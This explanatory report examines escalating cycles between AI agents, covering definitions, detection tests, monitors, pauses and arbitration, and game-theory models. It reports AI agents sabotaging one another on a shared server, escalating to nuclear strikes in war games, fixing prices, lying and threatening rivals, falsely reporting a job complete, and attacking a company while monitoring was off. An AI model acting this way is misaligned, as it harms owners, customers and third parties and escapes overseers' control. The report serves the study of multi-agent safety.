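# Detecting and interrupting escalating cycles between AI agents

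## What is an escalating cycle between agents?

An escalating cycle between AI agents is a series of replies in which each agent answers or undoes another agent's last move, and the cost, force or harm grows from round to round. It can arise wherever several agents work on the same thing, such as a codebase, a market or a message channel. The three broad remedies are monitoring to detect the cycle, a compulsory pause, and a binding decision by an outside party. Researchers have rarely tested these remedies directly on AI agents, and most experience with them comes from financial markets, computer networks, Wikipedia and human bargaining.

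*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a simple case. Anthropic started three copies of one model and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. At the start, none had any information that the others existed. Each kept replacing the others' work with its own version and took increasingly forceful steps to protect that version. Each instruction was an ordinary software task on its own, and the conflict arose from combining them.

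### Agents, harnesses, owners and shared state

An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome. The model does the planning. The software around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and returns the results to the model as new input. The harness can also hold an action back until a person approves it, or refuse to run another step. A limit in the harness therefore works even when the model plans to continue.

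Many copies of one model can run at once as separate agents. Each copy has its own instructions and record of events, so the three copies in Anthropic's experiment count as three agents.

An agent's owner is the person or organisation that deploys it and gives it its instructions (Reid and colleagues use the word "principal"). Two coding agents in one company may have the same owner, while a shop's pricing agent and a customer's shopping agent have different ones. A single owner can switch both agents off, but if there are two owners, nobody may have the authority to do that.

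Shared state is anything that several agents can change. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, uses the term for a database, file system or document that every agent reads and writes directly, without a coordinator. Here it also includes a live server, the prices on a marketplace and a queue of jobs. Agents can affect one another through shared state without exchanging messages, so Reid and colleagues count a common file system as a link between agents, as they do a message. At the start of the migration experiment, the server was the only link that mattered.

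### Productive repetition, loops, livelock and escalation

Repetition is a normal part of agents' work. For example, one agent drafts a reply to a customer, and another checks the draft against the product documentation and sends it back with a specific fault to fix. They repeat this until the checker accepts the draft. This repetition is productive because each step brings the task closer to completion. A high number of rounds may only mean that the task was hard.

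A loop is a run of repeated steps or messages that brings no progress. The same drafter and checker can fall into one if the drafter cannot fix the fault that the checker identifies. Anthropic's guide says that "the system oscillates without converging" in this case. The guide also describes a loop in which neither agent rejects the other's work. Agent A writes a finding into a shared document, agent B adds a follow-up, A responds to it, and so on. Every message is a reasonable reply to the one before it, but the bill for running the models keeps growing. Standard ways to stop agents from overwriting each other, such as locking a file while one of them edits it, do not end this kind of exchange. Anthropic advises giving the exchange its own stopping condition from the outset.

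Livelock is a loop in which agents keep acting but undo or return each other's work. For example, one agent renames a function to suit its module, and another renames it back. Computer scientists contrast livelock with deadlock, in which every agent waits for another and none acts. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes the standard example, in which two robots detect a coming collision and each retreats to let the other pass. If both then advance again, they meet again.

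The mechanism can be subtler among language-model agents, because each agent may be carefully maintaining its own work. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that edit shared data, describes a system in which every agent writes to one live copy. When a change affects another agent's work, the software notifies that agent, which then rewrites whatever the change made invalid. If A changes a value that B's work depends on, B's repair may alter something that A's work depends on. A then makes its own repair, which triggers another notification to B. The paper attributes this livelock to the lack of any rule for whose change comes first. Locks are also a poor fit, since an agent may spend minutes on a single step and would hold the lock all that time.

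Usage varies. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), for instance, uses "livelock" for a single agent that repeats its tool calls. In this report, that is a loop, because livelock requires at least two agents.

In an escalating cycle, agents keep responding to each other, as in livelock, but the stakes rise with each response. For example, one agent overwrites a file, the other restores it and locks the folder, and the first then removes the lock and the other agent's access to the machine.

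*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where the agents' goals differ. The two agents that keep renaming a function may only be miscoordinating, and a message between them could settle it. The migration agents were in conflict, because they could not all have carried out their instructions even with full information about one another. At least one had to give way or get new instructions. Incompatible goals do not make escalation inevitable, though. Theories of retaliation address why one reply would be harsher than the last.

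### A two-part test

An interaction is an escalating cycle if it keeps returning to an earlier state (recurrence) and each round costs more, or uses more force, than the round before (rise). A round is the stretch from one return to the next.

An escalating cycle requires both recurrence and rise. Two robots that step aside for each other all afternoon are in livelock, because they repeat the same behavior without escalating it. A migration that takes more work as it reaches the tangled parts of a program may simply involve a difficult program, and it isn't a cycle, because the files that the agent has finished stay finished.

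The hard part of testing for recurrence is deciding what counts as the same state. A computer system almost never returns to exactly the same state, because its logs grow and each agent leaves new files behind. The test therefore needs a description of the matter in dispute, and a good one for the migration case would be "which agent's version is running on the server". Even a sensible description, such as the positions of two robots, can miss a cycle. According to the study of mobile robots, some livelocks never revisit an earlier position, because the robots go through one avoidance manoeuvre after another, each in a new place, without making progress. A coarser description, such as "neither robot has passed the other", would catch this. But a description that is too coarse also catches healthy work, such as a job queue that returns to empty every night.

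Rise can also be hard to measure. Money, computing time and deleted files can be counted, but force can't, so whoever applies the test has to rank the possible moves beforehand. For example, they might rank overwriting a file below shutting down another agent's program, and that below locking its account. Real conflicts are uneven too. A quiet round in the middle of a worsening dispute breaks the strict inequality, so in practice the test has to look at the trend over several rounds.

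Reid and colleagues describe a price cycle that can meet the condition of recurrence without meeting the condition of rise. Many shopping agents look for the cheapest insurance or energy contract for their users. When one seller cuts its price slightly, the agents all switch to that seller at once. The surge in demand leads the seller to raise its price, the agents move together to whoever is now cheapest, and that seller raises its price too. If the swings stay the same size, the market is in a loop that wastes effort. The cycle is escalating if each overreaction sets off a larger one, which Reid and colleagues consider possible, even though no agent has attacked another.

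The test can also flag something harmless. In an ascending auction between two bidding agents, the lead passes back and forth and every bid is higher than the last, so the auction meets both conditions if "state" means who holds the top bid. But this is how an auction is supposed to work, so flagging it would be a false alarm, meaning an alarm on a productive or harmless interaction. The test identifies candidates, and judging whether they are harmful requires some knowledge of what the interaction is for.

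### Why a limit on each agent can miss the cycle

Giving every agent a limit, such as a maximum number of steps, can fail to stop a loop even within a single program. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a tool that searches agent software for loops that can run without an effective stop. The tool reports a failure only when the program contains a feedback path through an agent, the path reaches operations that cost money or add to stored data, and no effective bound covers the repetition. In the paper's analysis, a cap on an agent's turns within each call does not bound an outer cycle that evaluates the agent's answer and calls the agent again, unless the cap also governs that cycle. If the cap is ten turns and the evaluator rejects the answer fifty times, the agent can take 500 turns without exceeding its limit, because the count restarts with each call.

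The problem is worse between separate agents, because nobody has written down the outer cycle. No code in the migration experiment specified that the agents should replace one another's versions in turn. The cycle existed only in the order of events on the server. Each agent's own log would show that it installed its version, found the version gone and installed it again. The log of a persistent worker on an unreliable machine would look the same. Reid and colleagues write that failures of this kind "do not decompose across individual agents", and that some patterns in a population of agents cannot be observed from any one participant's position.

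Making each agent obedient is not enough either. Hammond and colleagues argue that agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. They also warn that errors that would be acceptable in isolation can compound in a network of agents.

A cap on each agent's total spending ends the cycle if the owner does not renew the budget, but it ends it late. The shared state then stays as the last agent left it, so the agent with the largest budget prevails whether or not it is right. A cap low enough to stop the dispute early would also cut off long, productive jobs. Limiting the cycle itself requires counting the rounds between the agents, which is possible only with access to the shared state or the messages that pass through it.

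### Monitoring, pausing and arbitration

A monitor is a program, model or person that watches the interaction and can raise an alarm. It looks for cycles that can't be seen in any single agent's log. It can fail by missing the cycle, raising so many false alarms that people stop responding, or raising a correct alarm that nobody has the power to act on.

A compulsory pause slows the cycle down and can take two forms. A cooling-off period forbids the parties to act on the matter in dispute for a set time. A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows activity when a measured threshold is crossed. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers when prices fall too fast. Breakers can work in stages, and Reid and colleagues describe a sequence from limiting the rate of activity to halting the whole system. They also discuss a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action,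 which would give companies, regulators and other agents more time to respond. A pause fails if nothing changes during it, because the agents resume with the same instructions and incompatible goals. Agents may also learn where the threshold lies and stay just below it. For breakers that protect a shared resource, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger conditions from participants.

An arbiter is an outside party, human or AI, whose decision binds the agents in dispute. A mediator is also an outsider, but can only help the agents agree. In the migration case, an arbiter could choose one language and tell the other two agents to stop, which would remove the cause of the conflict, while an alarm or a pause would leave it in place. But the arbiter may decide wrongly, be unable to enforce the decision, or decide too late. Reid and colleagues note that procedures for contesting an agent's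 commitments across organisations run only at human speed, and agents can go through many rounds before a person has read the complaint.

The remedies also depend on one another. Some measurement has to trigger a pause, and a slow arbiter may need a pause to keep the disputed work intact until it rules.

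## Do AI agents get stuck in escalating cycles?

AI agents do get stuck in escalating cycles when people give them incompatible tasks and enough access to interfere with one another. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's migration experiment, in which every model turned to sabotage, although one model almost always ended the conflict by agreement. Simulated nuclear crises between language models also escalated in nearly every game, but the design of the simulation may have encouraged this. Agents can also prolong friendly conversations with each other, which costs money even though there is no conflict. Most of this evidence comes from situations that people set up on purpose.

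### The migration experiment

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. In each run, the three copies worked for four hours, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). The Python program ran on a fourth machine, which all three could change. The target languages included Rust, Go and TypeScript.

The agents soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's user accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic reports that the sabotage grew more aggressive and occurred with every model. This meets both parts of the test for an escalating cycle, because the agents repeatedly took control of the server from one another and used increasingly aggressive methods to regain it.

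Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out. It ended by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, leaving the server to the remaining agent. It ended in a truce if all three agreed to stand down or reached some other agreement. The remaining episodes never settled.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or, in dozens of cases, never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

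The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. An owner whose systems were locked in the meantime would still have been harmed. Anthropic says that the Mythos models often locked out the other agents before resolving the conflict productively, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. Mythos 5 was much better at ending the conflict, but the result doesn't show that it was better at avoiding conflict in the first place.

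The truces usually began when an agent worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents then left messages for each other in files or in the notes attached to code changes. Many apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to decide which version would stay.

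Even after a truce in which two agents stand down, two of the three tasks remain undone, because only one version of the program can run on the server. The agents that lost the contest gave up their users' instructions under a procedure the agents had negotiated among themselves. That may well be the best available outcome, but the users had no part in choosing it.

Some agents held back even without an agreement. In one passage of reasoning, Mythos Preview considered removing the other agents' access, which it called "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the server unusable. An agent can therefore describe both the cycle and the harm its next move could do before deciding whether to make it.

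### What the migration experiment leaves open

Anthropic built the conflict into the experiment by giving incompatible instructions to agents that didn't know about each other and had enough authority over the server to lock each other out. Anthropic doesn't report varying these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. Telling the agents about each other at the start might have prevented much of the fighting, since many truces began when the agents discovered each other.

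Anthropic also does not report a version with a monitor, a compulsory pause or an arbiter, so the experiment shows the problem but does not test any of these three remedies. It does provide a baseline for testing them. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had many unsettled or violent episodes that a remedy could reduce. Mythos 5's share of truces could hardly rise, so a useful test with that model would have to measure the damage done before the truce.

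All the models came from one developer, and each episode used three copies of the same model. Anthropic notes that agents with the same model, harness and context tend to act alike. Three identical agents may escalate together, but they may also find it easier to agree on a way out. The experiment didn't test how agents from different developers interact.

Another experiment in the same post suggests that conflicts over code don't always escalate. Anthropic told groups of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game together over 12 hours. The agents proposed changes through pull requests, which keep a change separate from the shared version until someone merges it. In the runs with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them.

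These two models did worst in the migration experiment, yet here Anthropic describes abandoned work and no sabotage. At least two differences could explain this. The agents had a common project, so no agent's success required another's failure, and pull requests let an agent propose its own version without destroying anyone else's. Because the experiments differ in both respects, comparing them can't show which difference prevented sabotage. Newer models clashed less, but for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview this was mainly because they kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared a good deal of code and still merged most of its changes.

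Competing goals don't always produce escalation. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Instead of starting a price war, the agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any direct channel matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Price fixing harms customers, but it ends the conflict between sellers because they all gain from it. The migration agents had no such compromise. This may explain why agents colluded in one case and fought in the other, although Anthropic did not test it. Competition for a limited resource had another result when agents shared a job queue, which they flooded with requests.

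### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions, which they saw only as verbal descriptions. For the analysis, Payne placed the actions on a numerical scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (full strategic nuclear war), with the first use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons at 450.

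At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, or 20 of 21 according to *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026), a news report on the study. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. In 76% of the games, the conflict reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random "accident" in the simulation escalated it to full nuclear war. Payne included these accidents to represent errors and miscommunication.

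The models' responses to each other matter more for escalating cycles than these totals. Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions for which the opponent's next move was known. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them, and after 18% of those that involved the actual use of nuclear weapons. Some of the other replies may have kept the conflict at the same level rather than escalated it. But no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices.

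Recognising the danger did not reliably stop a model from escalating. In one game against itself, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the two sides were in an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then ordered a much larger nuclear attack, arguing that rivals everywhere would exploit any retreat. In a game against Gemini, it identified a similar spiral and chose to de-escalate.

#### The effect of deadlines

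Twelve of the games had a deadline, and nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the games with a deadline. The median of its highest escalation level was 175 in the open-ended games, which is below any use of nuclear weapons, and 900 in the games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline.

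Payne's explanation is that restraint amounts to certain defeat when a model is losing and time is running out. Half of the games with a deadline ended within two turns of it, which fits this account. But the effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached a median of about 850 with or without a deadline.

Payne acknowledges that the stakes also changed along with the time limit, because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as a contest over resources or fear of a first strike. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate their effects. Until someone does that, the games give a reason to suspect that deadlines are dangerous, but they don't establish how large the effect is.

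#### How much the game encouraged escalation

*AI Goes Nuclear* reports that a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, questioned whether the simulation rewarded escalation. Several features of the design support this concern. Every game produced a winner, so there was no shared success to aim for. Accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and they occurred in 86% of the games. The scenarios could also encourage escalation. In one, a model was told that its opportunity might not come again.

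The models had no tools and nothing real to damage, and a model may treat a war game as a contest to win. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial. He told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that models already advise human strategists. The 95% figure therefore describes this game, not the chance that agents escalate elsewhere.

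The differences between the models are more informative, because all of them faced the same rules. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini reached a level of 850 in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 575 in 19 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going above 125. The rules allowed escalation but didn't force it, and as in the migration experiment, much depended on which models played each other.

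### The relay conversation in *Agents of Chaos*

A loop between agents can also start with a simple request from an outsider. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to make agents fail. The agents had email accounts, file storage and Discord access, and could run commands on their own machines.

The idea for the test came from a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other repeatedly, panicked and shut one of them down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages, so they had not been in an endless loop.

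The researchers then tried to cause a real loop in four ways:

- One of them asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped.
- Ash then had to watch a file that it also had to keep updating. It set up two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the job was complete.
- Ash started a conversation with another agent, Flux, about their recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, but it resolved the confusion after about six minutes.
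- Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question.

The last attempt produced the long conversation for which the study is known, but accounts conflict on how long it lasted and whether the agents stopped on their own. According to the paper of February 2026, it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), and the owner eventually had to intervene. On the project's website, Shapira and colleagues say that it lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents themselves stopped the scheduled jobs that had kept it running. The website links its account to the original logs, so the shorter time is safer to rely on.

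On either account, this was a loop and not an escalating cycle. The agents never became hostile. They designed rules for working together that nobody had asked for. They were also following an instruction that gave them a reason to answer every message and no reason to stop. The more serious finding is that the instruction came from someone who didn't own the agents, while the owner bore the cost. For nine days, 60,000 tokens is a modest amount, fewer than 7,000 a day. The background programs from the second attempt could have been a more lasting problem, because they would have kept running after everyone had forgotten about them.

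### Friendly cycles

The journalist Evan Ratliff accidentally set off a more expensive loop. In the summer of 2025, he created a group of agents to run a technology company. *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, in Science News, recounts that he once asked them about their weekend, and several claimed to have been hiking. After Ratliff logged off, the agents kept planning a company trip to the wilderness until they had used up the $30 of credit he had paid for.

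Ratliff and his technical adviser then gave each agent a limited number of turns in a meeting. The limit capped the cost, but the agents often spent their turns complimenting one another. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Science News that agents in a team try to be "too agreeable". He was describing groups that compromise when they should defer to an expert, but the same tendency could help keep a friendly conversation going.

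Two agents may agree that a conversation is over and still be unable to end it. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an informal account of a weekend's testing, reports that two Claude models, each receiving the other's output directly, sometimes couldn't stop saying goodbye. Each farewell was a polite answer to the one before, and the software required an answer to every message.

Conversations like these can meet the test for an escalating cycle in a small way. A harness usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so each reply costs more than the last, even if the messages stay the same length. The cost rises slowly and a spending limit contains it, but a monitor that looks only for hostile language would miss it.

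Concessions can also escalate. In another *Agents of Chaos* case, Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected as insufficient every remedy Ash offered. Ash deleted the names from its stored memory, showed what it had removed, and agreed to leave the server. It also stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. It refused to hand over its full memory file or erase it entirely. Shapira and colleagues report that the cycle ended when Ash's owner told Ash that the server was Ash's own, and Ash immediately replied that it would stay. One party was a human who was deliberately pushing, so the case doesn't show that two agents would do the same.

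Agreement between agents can have serious consequences when they are already doing something harmful. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a group of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in 2026. The agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and one of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Each agent that joined gave the others another reason to continue, and no retaliation was involved.

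The strength of that influence is uncertain. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat on its task. The agents' remarks about their peers may therefore have justified a decision they would have made anyway. OpenAI had also deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident doesn't show whether a monitor would have caught the group in time.

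### How common are these cycles in deployed systems?

These cases show that cycles can happen, but they give no basis for estimating how often. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the migration experiment, which is evidence that something similar has occurred outside the laboratory, but it doesn't say how many times or among how many agents. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that certain failures exist and did not try to estimate their rates. They studied six named agents and invited people to break them.

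Sustained cycles may be uncommon among agents that depend heavily on people. Shapira and colleagues found that humans started most of their agents' actions, and that the agents usually asked for instructions even when they were allowed to act alone. Faults in the task-scheduling software may have contributed to this during the first part of the study. An agent that waits for a person after every step can't take part in a long exchange of retaliation, but agents lose that protection when they work longer and more independently.

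Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a much larger sample. It attracted around 200,000 verified agents, according to Science News. Ming Li, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, studied their interactions and found that votes and comments did not affect how the agents behaved. If agents hardly respond to one another, escalating cycles are unlikely. But people were behind many of the posts, and an agent that ignores a comment may still react when another agent deletes its files.

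Tests before release add little evidence because, according to Anderson, the reports that developers publish with new models contain almost no evaluations of several agents together. He names only some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena, in which Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels. Anthropic traced this behaviour to particular parts of the models' training, and it disappeared when the company left those parts out for Opus 4.8. A rate measured on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

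*When Agents Do Not Stop* searches the source code of agent programs for loops. This method can find loops that a program permits, but it can't measure how often they occur in use. Estimating that would require counting the times agents with incompatible instructions changed the same files, server or prices, including the times that ended without incident. Owners who keep only a separate log for each agent don't have that count.

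## Why does each reply make the next one worse?

When agents answer each hostile move with another, a single mistake can start a loop of retaliation. The loop becomes an escalating cycle when the replies also get larger from round to round. Most of the theory comes from mathematics and from contests between simple programs, and the clearest real example of growing replies involves two automated booksellers. Language models do retaliate in repeated games, but some forgive and others don't.

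### Retaliation after a mistake

The standard model of retaliation is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect (gain at the other's expense). Usually, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but two players who keep defecting each get 1 point a round instead of 3. Cooperating can score more over a long game because each player can punish the other's defections in later rounds.

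A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy won the computer tournaments that made the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on cooperation famous. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 points a round as long as neither makes a mistake. The table shows what happens if player A means to cooperate in round 2 but defects by accident.

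| Round | A's move | B's move | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defect (accident) | cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 |

The players keep taking turns defecting, and each now averages 2.5 points a round. Only another mistake can end the exchange. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both have defected in the same round, so they keep copying each other's defection and earn 1 point each a round until someone makes another mistake.

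Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, call the probability of such accidents the noise level. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels, because when mistakes are rare, so are the lucky mistakes that restore cooperation. If 1% of moves go wrong, a spell of mutual defection lasts about 50 rounds on average. Over a long enough game, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, half taking turns to defect and a quarter in mutual defection. They average 2.25 points per round, the same as two players choosing at random, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry.

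This is still a loop by the two-part test. The players keep returning to the same state, but the tenth defection does no more damage than the first.

### Generosity and contrition

A generous tit-for-tat player always answers cooperation with cooperation, but sometimes lets a defection go unpunished. Forgiving more often ends disputes sooner but makes the player easier to exploit, so the right rate of forgiveness depends on how much an opponent could gain by cheating.

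Suppose the generous player forgives a defection with probability *g*, and the opponent defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The opponent gains 2 points by defecting (5 instead of 3). In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and the opponent then loses 3 points (0 instead of 3). If the game is long enough for the next round to count as much as this one, defecting once gains the opponent nothing on average if 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, so *g* can be at most one third. An opponent who defects in every round gets 5 points when forgiven and 1 when punished, an average of 1 + 4*g*. This is no more than the 3 points from cooperating if *g* is at most one half. The first limit is stricter, so the player should forgive one defection in three.

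Molander's general formula and *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) give the same answer. (The Stanford entry gives 25% for these payoffs, but its formula also yields one third.) At a rate of one third, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average, and the chance of five or more is about 13%.

Generosity works best when mistakes are uncommon. As the error rate approaches one half, a player's moves carry almost no information about its intentions, and the best reply is to defect every time.

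A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistakes. It tracks each player's standing, which is lost by defecting without provocation and regained by cooperating. Defecting against a player in bad standing doesn't count as an offence if one's own standing is good. If A defects by accident, B retaliates once, A cooperates during the retaliation, and both cooperate from then on. A only has to refrain from answering the punishment, and doesn't have to convince B that the defection was an accident.

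Contrition works if both players agree about who did what. Boerlijst and colleagues show that it corrects errors of action but fails after errors of perception. If B wrongly believes that A is in bad standing, B punishes A, who sees no reason to accept the punishment, and the two retaliate against each other as in tit-for-tat. AI agents that read one another's interference as hostility, as in Anthropic's migration experiment, are closer to this case. Each agent can regard itself as the injured party and so see no reason to be contrite.

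The best strategy depends on the other players. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found generosity highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrition restored cooperation faster and without the risk of exploitation. They also tested Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one, and judged it not robust. Pavlov did better in Nowak and Sigmund's evolutionary simulations, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. About 90% of their runs ended in steady cooperation, and strategies close to Pavlov dominated nearly 92% of those. However, Pavlov does poorly among players that always defect.

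A player can also watch for the cycle itself. A player using omega tit-for-tat keeps a measure of whether the two sides are taking turns to defect. When the measure passes a threshold, the player cooperates and resets it. Omega tit-for-tat was one of the two highest-scoring strategies in a 2000s rerun of Axelrod's tournament, where ordinary tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty. It lets one player detect and interrupt the cycle without an outside authority, but only if the opponent will respond to a cooperative move.

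### When replies grow

A conflict can grow only if the replies can vary in size. Suppose each of agent A's replies is *a* times as large as B's last move, and each of B's is *b* times as large as A's. Each full round then multiplies the size of A's move by *ab*, so after *n* rounds it is (*ab*)ⁿ times as large. The conflict grows if *ab* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. It can therefore escalate even when one agent always responds mildly, if the other overreacts enough.

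Two booksellers on Amazon showed this by accident in 2011. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a member of his lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies priced at well over a million dollars each. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

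Each rule makes some sense alone. The seller profnath apparently wanted to be cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if an order came in, so it needed a markup to cover the cost. Multiplying the two factors gives about 1.268, so the prices rose by about 27% a round and tenfold in roughly ten rounds. On one day that Eisen watched, both copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million, and by evening bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping (The Register, 2011).

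Both programs were fixed formulas, not language models, which is why the arithmetic fits so exactly. Neither had a concept of being attacked, so neither was retaliating, and each seller carried out its rule correctly. The harm was slight, since nobody had to buy the book.

Whether retaliation grows depends on the value of *ab*. In tit-for-tat, each player returns exactly what it received, so *ab* equals 1 and an accidental defection neither grows nor fades. Generous players retaliate two thirds of the time, so the expected amount of retaliation shrinks by a third with each reply. When moves can vary in force, a mistake may start a dispute, but the strength of the replies determines whether it grows, continues or fades.

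The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had used the same idea to describe arms races between states. In his model, *x* and *y* are the two sides' stocks of weapons, and they change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's weapons, and *α* and *β* measure how strongly the burden of its own weapons holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* are standing grievances, which push a side to arm even if the other has no weapons (*g* here is unrelated to forgiveness). If B's stock stayed fixed, A's would settle at *k*/*α* times B's, plus a constant. The ratio *k*/*α* therefore corresponds to *a*, and *l*/*β* corresponds to *b*. The race escalates without limit when *kl* is greater than *αβ*, which is the same as *ab* being greater than 1.

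Richardson's burden term slows escalation, but it may be weak for an agent whose owner pays the bills, unless the harness gives the agent a budget or shows it the cost. Incompatible instructions resemble the standing grievance in Richardson's model. They restart the conflict even after someone has restored everything to its original condition, and even when *ab* is below 1, they can keep the two sides fighting at a steady level.

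The model doesn't explain why an agent would choose a harsher reply. In a fight over a server, one plausible reason is that an agent that only restores its own version can expect to lose it again, so locking the other agent out seems like a more lasting fix. Each side then escalates to end the conflict, which gives the other the same reason to escalate.

### How language models play repeated games

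Early experiments found quick retaliation and almost no forgiveness. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 played against an agent that defected once and cooperated in every round afterwards. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. This is much harsher than tit-for-tat, which resumes cooperating after the other player cooperates once. But the number of rounds was known in advance, and a purely self-interested player would defect throughout such a game. The result may therefore reflect calculation as well as a lack of forgiveness.

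*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) makes that explanation less likely to be complete. Two GPT players told to care about fairness cooperated nearly 100% of the time. But when one of these players cooperated and its opponent defected, the player that had cooperated did so again in the next round only about 2% of the time. Such a pair can therefore appear peaceful until one player defects by accident.

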